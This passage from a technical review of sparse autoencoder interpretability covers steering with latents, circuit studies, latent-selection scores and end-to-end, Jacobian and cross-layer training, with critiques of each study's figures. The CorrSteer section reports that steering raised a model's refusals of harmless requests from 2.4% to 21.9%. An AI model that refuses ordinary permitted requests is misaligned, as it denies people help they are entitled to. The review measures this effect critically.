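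Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between pairs of concepts in the SAEs' training data from 0.1 to 0.9, and the pattern of unwanted effects hardly changed, so these correlations do not fully explain the effects. The strength of the edits is a more plausible cause, because a value five times the maximum is far outside the model's ordinary range. The study also used probes in place of the model's output, so it did not measure how much the generated text would change.

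A second result seems to contradict the first. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the effect was close to the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.93. They infer that the latents act on separate subspaces, but a linear response would give the same result. If adding an edit Δ to the activation changes the evidence for a concept by g · Δ, then adding two edits a and b changes it by g · a + g · b, whether or not their directions overlap. Additivity makes combined edits easier to predict, provided someone has first measured each edit's side effects.

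The effect of a latent can also change from one prompt to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* distinguishes *value-like* latents, which represent fixed information such as a city's country, from *pointer-like* latents, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. The researchers ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded the vector of changes in the logits, Δ. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of contexts:

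C = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠k} cos(Δ_i, Δ_k)

If ablating the latent always pushes the logits in the same direction, C is 1. Other measures show whether the logit changes lie along one line with varying sign, form several clusters, or stay within a few dimensions.

Consistent directions were rare. The 239 pointer-like latents selected came from four tasks and three SAEs, and some appear in more than one task. Only three had a single consistent direction, and another three stayed within a few dimensions. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the categories. The researchers used RAVEL to select value-like latents that help to change a city's country. Of the 10,632 with enough data, about 19% had some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 had a single consistent direction.

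Yet ablating some of the pointer-like latents together made the model fail at applying rules. In one task, the model had to produce the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Ablating nine TopK latents reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating random sets reduced it only to 94%. The nine latents had been selected by their activity, so a purely correlational criterion had found latents with a joint causal effect.

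Inconsistent logit changes are weak evidence against a functional label. A latent that supports copying should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and these are different directions in logit space. A fairer test would be to ablate the latent and measure the logit of the word the model should copy. The low consistency of value-like latents is more surprising, because a latent that represents a country should favour similar words in different prompts. All these results come from one layer of one model, and the cutoffs between categories are a matter of choice. Even so, anyone who plans to steer with a latent should test it on varied prompts, since an average over prompts could hide opposite effects.

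### Circuits made of latents

The best early evidence that people can find and use causal latents also came from groups of latents. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) inserted SAEs throughout a model and kept each SAE's error term, so the model's output stayed the same until they edited a latent. They used attribution to estimate how much each latent contributed to a chosen output. The latents with the largest contributions, and the connections between them, form a *circuit*.

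Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that was trained on a language model's activations to recognise professions but had learned to rely on gender, because the two coincided in its training data. They found the latents that contributed most to the classifier's output, judged which of them concerned gender, and ablated those. The classifier then relied much less on gender and recognised professions better when the two no longer coincided. Human labels predicted the effect of the intervention well enough to be useful here, but the researchers only had to sort latents that attribution had already identified as important, which is easier than finding causal latents by their labels alone.

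Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked two further questions about circuits: whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether removing them damages that task more than others. Most of their work concerns attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, but they repeated it with GemmaScope latents in Gemma-2-2B. They paired each prompt x with a corrupted version x′ that has a different answer, and scored each latent by

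(z_j(x′) − z_j(x)) · ḡ_j

where ḡ_j is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to the latent, averaged over five points between the two inputs. The top 10% of the latents with a nonzero score form the prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the latents that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

On average, the task's circuit covered only 17.3% of a prompt's circuit. Coverage was 41% for addition but 2–5% for Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks recurred much more, at 91–100%, but they were not at all specific to a task. With SAEs that had four times as many latents, coverage by latents was about the same on two of the three tasks tested and slightly lower on addition.

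The latents that did recur were often important. Ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition, and 55–72% of it on the science questions and a multiple-choice task about colours. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26–31% of accuracy on these four tasks. The circuits are therefore partly task-specific, but they also contain latents the model needs more generally. Across all six tasks, the average gap between the two kinds of ablation was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, nearly the same as for circuits of neurons.

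The latent circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons. This is hard to reconcile with Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as latents. However, the latents and neurons here come from different parts of the model, since the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream and the neurons are inside the MLPs.

In indirect object identification, the task with two names, a circuit averaged over prompts can miss the important latents. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents that recurred across these prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own circuit, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from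 prompt to prompt.

That explanation is plausible, but the second ablation was also much larger. Across the tasks, about 10,700 to 31,100 latents received a nonzero score on each prompt, so a prompt's own circuit contains roughly 1,100 to 3,100 latents. Removing that many could damage the model regardless of what they represent. A fairer comparison would ablate only the 256 highest-scoring latents on each prompt and, separately, random sets of the same size.

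## Choosing latents with causal effects from a trained dictionary

Standard SAEs had already learned the latents in those circuits, so an ordinary dictionary contains at least some latents with large effects. Disappointing results with single latents may therefore come from picking the wrong ones. Arad and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They argue that people choose latents by the texts that activate them, that many latents chosen this way are useless for steering, and that a test of each latent's effect that takes little compute can find better ones without retraining.

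### Input and output scores

Both of their scores start from a latent's logit-lens list, ℓ, which contains the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most directly. For the *input score*, they take 20 to 100 texts on which the latent is strongly active and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If T is this set of tokens, then

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

The "primary" latent from the first section has an input score of 0.822 because about 82% of its top-activating tokens are also on its logit-lens list. The "hair" latent scores 0 because none of its top-activating tokens are on its list.

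The *output score* requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent's value by 10 times the largest latent value on that prompt. They then find the token in ℓ that the model ranks highest as the next word. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(after the edit) − P(before the edit)

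On a neutral prompt, P is close to zero before the edit, so a single forward pass is usually enough. The rank also hardly affects the output score, which in practice is the probability of one token. A token at rank r can have a probability of at most 1/r, so a token with a probability of 0.01 must be among the top 100. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is more than 0.999 for that token.

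The "hair" latent scores 0.808, which means that after the edit, the model gives a single token such as "hair" a probability of about 81% as the continuation of "In my experience,". The "primary" latent scores 0.000005, so even the most likely token on its list has a probability of only about five in a million. The edit uses a multiplier of 10, which is stronger than useful steering usually is. For three latents that steered well, the best multiplier was between 1.6 and 6.

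Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores tended to be low. Only a few latents scored high on both.

Even those few may be poor choices for steering. One latent in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Its logit-lens list starts with variants of "contact", but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", as if "contact" had just appeared in the text. The "primary" latent behaves the same way, but "lenses" is also on the "contact" latent's list, and the output score counts any token on the list as a success.

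A latent with a low output score can still have causal effects, because the score only counts next-token effects that the logit lens predicted. The query specialists that Liu and Deng found act on the next layer's attention, so they could have large effects and still score close to zero.

### Whether the output score predicts steering

To test the score, Arad and colleagues steered with each latent on 50 neutral openings, generated up to 20 tokens each time, and counted how many of those tokens were on the latent's logit-lens list. Without any filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per text. Removing the latents with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of them, raised the average by around 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random had no significant effect.

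Some of this gain comes from avoiding early layers. Using only later layers raised the average to about 0.8 without filtering, and filtering still helped within those layers.

The test is also partly circular, since the output score and the count of generated tokens both use the logit-lens list. The experiment shows that one forward pass can predict what happens over 20 tokens of text, which is useful. But it doesn't show that a latent produces the concept in its label. Showing that would require a test that defines the concept without using the logit-lens list.

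### The gain on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced such a test and concluded that SAEs steer poorly. They took 500 concepts for each layer from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically generated labels for latents, and steered with the latent that had each label. A language model judged every steered text, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The text's score is the harmonic mean,

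3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. For each concept, they chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B and then removed latents with output scores below 0.1. The table compares their averages with those that Wu and colleagues reported, including the results for prompting and for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights:

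| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the output-score filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The headline claim is a two- to threefold improvement in the score, but the filter accounts for only about half of the gain on average. At layer 20, the score rose by 0.355, with 0.102 from the changed setup and 0.253 (71%) from the filter. At layer 31, it rose by 0.330, with 0.247 from the changed setup and 0.083 (25%) from the filter. The filter multiplied the unfiltered score in the changed setup by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

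Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores differ from the original ones because they sampled different instructions, or because the judge is unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, took most instructions from other datasets and chose the steering strength by a different rule. They also averaged each of the three ratings over the test instructions before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each text first. Averaging first can only raise the result. For example, one fluent text might include the concept but ignore the instruction (C = 2, I = 0, F = 2), while another follows the instruction but omits the concept (C = 0, I = 2, F = 2). Under AxBench's method, both texts score zero, so the average is zero. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2.

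These changes make it unreliable to compare the filtered SAE score directly with the scores for LoRA and prompting, which come from the original setup. A direct comparison would put filtered SAEs at 91% of LoRA's score at layer 20 and 81% at layer 31, and at about half of prompting's score.

AxBench assigns one latent to each concept, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average, while the steered texts for the remaining concepts stay the same. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained, but their averages imply an upper limit. At layer 20, the average was 0.293 over all concepts and 0.546 over those that remained. If a fraction f remained, they contributed 0.546f to the overall average. Since no score is negative, 0.546f cannot exceed 0.293, so f is at most 54%. The same calculation gives a limit of 82% at layer 31. LoRA and prompting were scored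 on all 500 concepts. If each removed concept scored zero instead of being left out, filtering could lower the SAE's average but not raise it.

On these two layers, the output score identified in advance many of the latents that would steer badly. This result is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, that SAEs are good for steering if you select the right latents. The score is useful to someone who can choose between several latents for the same concept, but the experiment did not test whether a better one was available.

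Even the narrower claim may not hold for other models. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested the filter on 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same texts for every filter and measuring the average score as the share of concepts kept varied. In the paper's own filter, a language model judges descriptions of what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. This filter scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the output score, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

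### Other ways to measure the effect

One alternative is to ignore the logit-lens list and measure how much a latent changes the whole prediction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, define the model's token confidence from its k most likely next tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

The sum runs over those k tokens. C_k is lowest when the k tokens share all the probability equally, and it rises as one of them comes to dominate, so Wang and colleagues are mistaken in reading a lower value as a sharper prediction. The mistake does not affect their selection, because they amplify a latent, measure the change in C_k, and prefer latents that change it a lot in either direction. Across three models, selecting latents this way gave steering scores that were on average 52.5% higher than selecting them by the output score.

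That figure probably overstates how well the method works. After ranking the latents, Wang and colleagues divided them into tiers, tested how well each tier steered, and kept the best tier for each SAE, so they selected partly on the outcome they wanted to improve. The change in confidence also doesn't measure content, and an edit that damages the model could cause a large change too.

Their study also compared 90 SAEs to see whether those with more interpretable latents were better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Among latents selected by the change in confidence, the correlation was close to zero. Someone choosing latents for steering therefore can't rely on a good interpretability score.

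Gradients are cheaper than testing latents one by one. Guo and colleagues found that sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, used a similar estimate to study question answering. They multiplied each latent's value by the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to that value, averaged the result over the tokens of the prompt, and zeroed the latents with the highest averages. As a comparison, they zeroed the latents with the highest average activation. They used only questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, so accuracy without the edits was 100%. These are the results for an SAE at layer 9:

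| Latents zeroed | Accuracy, chosen by activation | Accuracy, chosen by gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

The size of the edits is unlikely to explain the difference, because the latents chosen by activation by definition have the largest average values. Removing the SAE error term doesn't explain it either, since accuracy stayed at 100% when only the least influential latent was zeroed. The two methods also chose mostly different latents. When each selected about 50, only 18% of those with the highest activations were also among the most influential.

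Shu and colleagues had much less success when they tried to produce a new answer. They zeroed the top latents for one question and inserted those from another question about the same passage. With ten latents, the model gave the other question's answer 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the latents were chosen by activation. Latents that are necessary for an answer may therefore not be enough to produce it in another context. This matters for steering, where people more often want to add a behaviour than remove one.

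### Selecting by correlation

In AxBench, choosing latents by correlation improved detection but not steering, as expected if correlation is a poor guide to causal effects. Wu and colleagues replaced the latent that had the right label with the one that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The average detection score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

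Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got a much better result from a similar idea. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured how well its activation frequency in a post predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They also required a minimum output score, but removing this requirement made only a modest difference. On several forums, the selected latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting.

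The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop topics that no latent matched well. Jørgensen and Hansen's topics were probably easier too, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels. Still, their results suggest that bad labels explain part of the original SAE score, and that a latent with an accurate label for a common topic often promotes that topic.

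*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects latents by correlation and then tests them by intervention. It measures each latent's activation while the model generates an answer, and correlates this with whether the answer was correct. In each layer, it takes the latent with the highest positive correlation and steers by adding that latent's decoder direction, multiplied by its average activation on correct answers. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. Refusals of harmful requests in HarmBench rose from 46.6% to 73.8%, although the test had only 108 examples and the results varied a lot between runs. Accuracy on maths word problems fell from 54.4% to 40.3%.

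Despite these gains, the detailed results support the distinction between correlation and causation. Even the latent with the highest correlation in any layer had no effect on the HarmBench average, which stayed at 46.6%. Correlation also suggested that subtracting the directions of latents that were more active on wrong answers would help, but doing so in every layer reduced accuracy on one set of questions about social bias from 75.4% to 12.2%.

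One version of CorrSteer keeps only the latents that improve results on validation data. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 latents passed for HarmBench and 24 for MMLU, but only 5 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. How well a correlation predicts a useful effect therefore depends heavily on the task. Some latents that passed may have had no real effect, since chance alone can produce a small improvement.

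CorrSteer has two advantages over choosing latents from top-activating texts. It uses activations on the tokens that the model generates, which are closer to the output, and it correlates them with the model's success instead of a topic in the input. Guo and colleagues' proof does not mean that such a method must fail, because correlations can still find good candidates for testing.

The controls are less convincing. With randomly chosen latents, accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3%. The paper calls this comparable to chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the edits probably stopped the model from giving valid answers. A better control would use latents that leave the model able to answer.

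Even when the selected latents have an effect, it may not be the intended one. In one run, steering with the HarmBench latents raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4% to 60.4%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests even more, from 2.4% to 21.9%. These latents make the model refuse more often, so it would be misleading to call them latents for recognising harm.

### Using the geometry of the dictionary

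It may be possible to predict how easily a latent can steer a model before running the model. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard a latent is to steer with by finding the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. It compares this coefficient with how crowded the dictionary is around the latent, measured as the average cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the 50 nearest decoder directions.

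At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, latents in more crowded regions needed smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, with no clear relationship at layer 24. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about −0.2. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the coefficient needed among latents that reached the threshold. Including the latents that did not reach it made the correlation positive, so a rule based on the Gemma results would predict the wrong direction for Qwen.

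Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a latent in a crowded region also activates its neighbours, which add to the effect if they also concern refusal. As evidence, they found that the neighbours of easily steered latents pointed more towards refusal. But steering adds the same vector whether or not the dictionary contains other latents nearby, so crowding itself cannot be the cause. More likely, an SAE learns many similar directions where activations related to refusal vary a lot, and steering in that region has a large effect.

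Geometry is also not a way to find causal latents from scratch. Khan and colleagues first kept latents that were more active on safety-related prompts, then removed those that barely changed the output when clamped. They studied only refusal and did not measure side effects, which could be worse in crowded regions.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, also use neighbours, but to recover latents that a ranking by statistical score may miss. Because of feature splitting, latents for the same concept can have similar decoder directions but very different scores. Their method takes high-scoring latents as a core, adds the nearest neighbours of each from a larger pool of candidates, and gives less weight to neighbours less similar to the core.

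They added this step to four existing selection methods and tested each on two models and three tasks. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. Splitting is therefore probably a real but minor reason these methods miss useful latents. Because the methods can steer with a hundred or more latents at once, the results give little evidence about whether any single latent is causal.

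### What selection cannot supply

Every method in this section works only if the dictionary contains a suitable latent. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations with realistic feature frequencies, even the best SAE recovered fewer than half of the features, so no ranking of its latents could have found the rest. If Ma and Liang are right that a sparsity penalty favours latents for the words that accompany reasoning over latents for reasoning itself, a better search may only find a better latent for those words.

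The output score also favours latents that promote a single token. Suppose editing a latent raises each of 20 words on its logit-lens list to a probability of 4%. The words have a combined probability of 80%, but the output score is only about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove the latent. A latent that raises the single word "hair" to a probability of 80% would pass. Latents that make text more polite, or that help the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt, may have no characteristic tokens.

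AxBench is unlikely to reveal this bias because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, its labels are also biased towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A filter that keeps latents for particular words can therefore score well on the benchmark without helping to steer a broader behaviour. If the dictionary has no usable latent for that behaviour, the remaining option is to train another dictionary, perhaps with a method that produces fewer inert latents.

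## Training dictionaries to preserve the model's outputs

Standard training compares an activation only with its reconstruction, so one way to get fewer inert latents is to include the model's output in the loss. Braun and colleagues did this with *end-to-end SAEs*, which need far fewer active latents than standard SAEs to preserve the output. It is less clear whether the individual latents in these SAEs have stronger or more predictable effects.

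### The end-to-end loss

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a standard one. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its next-token probabilities, y.
2. Replace the activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction.
3. Run the later layers on the reconstruction, which gives new probabilities, ŷ.
4. Update the SAE to reduce the loss, leaving the model's own weights frozen.

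The loss is

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ_j |z_j|

where φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The loss does not include the squared error, so the SAE can leave out any part of the activation that the output does not depend on. In the earlier toy example, this loss would select the coordinate that determines the output, not the one with more variance.

A second version also compares activations in later layers. If the SAE is at layer l of a model with L layers, the loss is

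KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ_j |z_j| + β/(L − l) Σ_k ‖â_k − a_k‖²

The last sum runs over the layers k after l and before the output. The vector a_k is the original activation at layer k, â_k is the activation there when the model runs on the reconstruction, and β sets the weight of this term. The sum leaves out layer l itself, so the SAE can still drop parts of the activation that don't affect later layers.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that preserve the model's output about equally well. The last column shows how much cross-entropy, the model's usual prediction loss, rises above the unmodified model's 3.139 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

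| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At layer 6, both end-to-end types raised cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE at equal sparsity. The advantage was smaller at layer 10. With 62 to 75 active latents there, the end-to-end types raised cross-entropy by 0.131 and 0.144, which is 65% and 71% of the standard SAE's 0.202.

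End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training, because each step has to run the later layers and pass gradients back through them. At layer 6, it took over 11 hours on one GPU, compared with just under 5 for standard training. The extra compute is unlikely to explain the better results, since doubling the standard SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary by two-thirds made no noticeable difference.

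The cross-entropy results partly reflect what each SAE was trained to do. Still, the difference in sparsity suggests that a standard SAE uses many of its active latents to represent variation that hardly affects the output. Some of the reduction in active latents comes from merging narrow ones. In one cluster of similar decoder directions, the standard SAE had 67 latents that promote words such as "However" and "Finally" in different contexts, while the later-layer version had 3. But in a cluster of latents for line breaks and the marker between documents, the later-layer version had 48 and the standard SAE had 2.

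### Reaching the same output by another route

A reconstruction could preserve the model's output through a different computation. For example, a latent might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. The latent would then affect the output without explaining how the original model works.

This concern led Braun and colleagues to develop the later-layer version. When they compared the three SAEs from the table, the plain end-to-end SAE had much larger errors than the standard one at every later layer. The later-layer version's errors were close to the standard SAE's in the later layers, although it was not trained to reconstruct the activation at layer 6.

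Part of the plain end-to-end SAE's error comes from reconstructions that are too short. After the first token, its reconstructions at layer 6 were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 56% for the later-layer version and 92% for the standard SAE. A vector that is too short can still work because the model normalizes the residual stream before each layer reads it, but whatever later layers add is then larger relative to the reconstruction. Adjusting for length reduced the end-to-end SAEs' errors considerably but left the overall pattern the same.

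In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that the agreement with the original output can also be fragile. They moved activations at layer 6 towards the reconstructions from these SAEs and then further in the same direction. With both end-to-end types, the output changed little up to a distance of about 50 and then changed sharply. The average distance between two activations at this layer is about 82. The end-to-end SAEs therefore make large errors in directions that have little effect on the output until the activation has moved past a certain distance.

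The later-layer version is the safer choice for claims about the original model. It needs about nine more active latents per token than the plain version, but keeps the later activations much closer to their original values.

### Random seeds and Goodhart's law

The plain end-to-end SAE also learned quite different latents when Braun and colleagues changed the random seed, which suggests that many sets of latents can produce nearly the same output. The standard SAE and the later-layer version each learned similar latents from both seeds, so matching later activations again seems to help. It may help less in larger dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose's standard SAEs shared only a minority of their latents across seeds.

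A latent that is unstable across training runs can still affect the model's output. Two dictionaries could divide the same activation differently, and ablating a latent from either could change the output. But a claim that the model uses a particular latent is harder to defend if another training run would not have produced it.

Another objection is based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Researchers had used the rise in cross-entropy to judge SAEs, and end-to-end training optimizes something very close to it. Braun and colleagues reply that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly.

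The reply is reasonable if the aim is a compact dictionary that preserves the model's outputs, but less convincing if it is to find latents whose effects match their labels.

### All the latents together and each latent alone

The KL term depends only on the complete reconstruction, so two dictionaries that produce the same reconstruction get the same KL divergence, even if they divide it between latents differently. Only the sparsity penalty then distinguishes them, and it can be lower for the less useful dictionary.

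Suppose a model adds a vector u to its activation when a text is French and a vector v when it is formal. Both vectors have length one and they are perpendicular. One dictionary has a latent for each property. Another has three latents, for informal French, formal text in other languages, and formal French. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly:

| Text | Activation | Total latent value, two latents | Total latent value, three latents |
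| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal French | u | 1 | 1 |
| Formal, not French | v | 1 | 1 |
| Formal French | u + v | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The end-to-end loss is therefore lower for the second dictionary. The texts that activate its first latent most strongly are all in French, so somebody might name it "French". But ablating this latent on formal French text does nothing, because it is inactive there. Ablating the latent that is active removes the formality as well as the French. A standard SAE's loss is also lower for the second dictionary, so end-to-end training leaves an existing problem unsolved.

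Real end-to-end SAEs seem to have this trouble. This may be why they scored lower on RAVEL, the test of editing one fact at a time, than SAEs with a similar prediction loss. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* offers two possible explanations. One is that end-to-end training cannot shuffle activations from different texts, so the examples in each batch are correlated. The other is that the latents reflect the model's computation faithfully but are too entangled to score well on the benchmark. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 sequences when fine-tuning existing SAEs made little difference, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

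Label quality does not settle the question either. Braun and colleagues found no difference in automated interpretability scores between standard SAEs and the later-layer version at similar sparsity. In *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), three raters who did not know which SAE each latent came from found end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. Both studies judged latents by the texts that activate them, so neither tested the latents' effects.

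### A short fine-tune

Much of the improvement in prediction loss does not require end-to-end training from the start. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Adam Karvonen trained an SAE on squared error for most of its data and then added the KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this final stage is

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

Training recalculates α for every batch but treats it as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out. With α held constant, a 1% fall in the KL divergence lowers the loss by as much as a 1% fall in the squared error. The total also stays on the scale of the original loss, so the sparsity penalty from the first stage should still have about the right weight. Without this adjustment, someone would have to balance the two losses by hand, and they differed by a factor of 50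 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer.

The fine-tune removed 20–50% of the extra cross-entropy caused by the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen compared it with end-to-end training on the same 500 million tokens, using SAEs with 65,000 latents. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the fine-tuned SAE did as well or better in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and had not converged. The end-to-end SAEs in this comparison also trained on squared error at their own layer. Neither of Braun and colleagues' losses includes that term, so the result may not hold for those losses.

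Several other corrections achieved much of the same improvement. A rank-two change to the SAE's weights, which is a very simple correction, gave more than half of it. Small networks added after the SAE gave about 60%. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adapts the language model to a fixed SAE, though people would then be interpreting a slightly different model. Combining such methods with the fine-tune added little, so they probably all correct the same simple error.

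If so, the fine-tune mainly improves how the latents work together and may do little for inert latents. On SAEBench, it raised RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but lowered them somewhat for TopK SAEs. The clearest benefit is for circuit analysis, where a better reconstruction should leave less of the model's behaviour in the SAE error term.

### Sparse connections between latents

Even if two SAEs have sparse codes, each latent in the second may depend slightly on every active latent in the first. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make these dependencies sparse too. They trained one SAE on the input to an MLP block and another on its output. Let z_j be a latent in the first SAE and s_i a latent in the second. To find how s_i depends on z_j, they decode the first code, run the MLP and encode the result. The derivative

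J_ij = ∂s_i / ∂z_j

then measures how much s_i changes for each unit of z_j. The matrix of these derivatives is the *Jacobian*, and the loss penalizes their absolute values:

MSE_in + MSE_out + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

The first two terms are the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and k is the number of active latents in each code. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. But only derivatives between active latents can be nonzero, so with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 to compute. On the smallest model, training a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single standard SAE, so the penalty added only about six minutes to the time needed to train two.

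For Pythia-410M, the best trade-off was near λ = 0.5, where the Jacobian was much sparser than with standard SAEs and prediction loss was only slightly worse. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. Larger penalties damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE.

A derivative describes only very small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger one. They lowered an input latent by 1, where the median value was 2.5, and compared the change in each active output latent with the derivative. The two matched almost exactly in size for 97.7% of pairs. In a separate sample of 10,000 relationships between latents, 88% were linear and another 10% were linear above a threshold. Most failures occurred when the edit pushed an output latent below its threshold. The test covers only output latents that were already active, so it gives little evidence about edits that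 would activate new ones.

The connections also seem to reflect something the model learned. Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, and the penalty had a larger relative effect there. This is better evidence of learning than readable labels, which Heap and colleagues often found just as easily in random networks.

However, nothing in the loss rewards a latent for having an effect. If the MLP ignores an input latent, all derivatives with respect to that latent are zero and it adds nothing to the penalty, so the penalty may favour such latents. The loss also contains no term for the model's final output. The method can make effects easier to trace from one latent to the next, but we should not expect it to reduce the number of inert latents. So far, the method applies to one MLP at a time, and only to an older MLP design that most recent language models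 don't use.

### Predicting the next layer's code

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) combines an output loss with connections between layers. Its method, S2S, trains a separate encoder and decoder for every layer of the model. The encoder turns the activation entering the layer into a sparse code, and the decoder uses that code to predict the activation leaving the layer. Each pair is strictly a *transcoder*, because the activation it predicts is different from its input.

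Training has two phases. In the first, each transcoder has 64 active latents and learns to predict the next activation, while the last one learns to match the model's output probabilities. In the second, the number of active latents falls to 32 and training proceeds backwards from the output. The last transcoder again minimizes the KL divergence from the original output. Training then freezes it and moves to the layer before, whose transcoder minimizes

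‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

Here z_{t+1} is the next layer's code for the model's real activation, and ẑ_{t+1} is its code for the activation that the current transcoder predicts. Once this transcoder is trained, it provides the target for the one before it, and so on back to the first layer. This is meant to make the last code keep the information that matters for the output, and each earlier code keep the information required for the next one.

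The order of training affects the results. For GPT-2 Large, the main measure of sentiment steering was 0.197 when training ran backwards, 0.174 when it ran forwards and 0.160 when the order was random.

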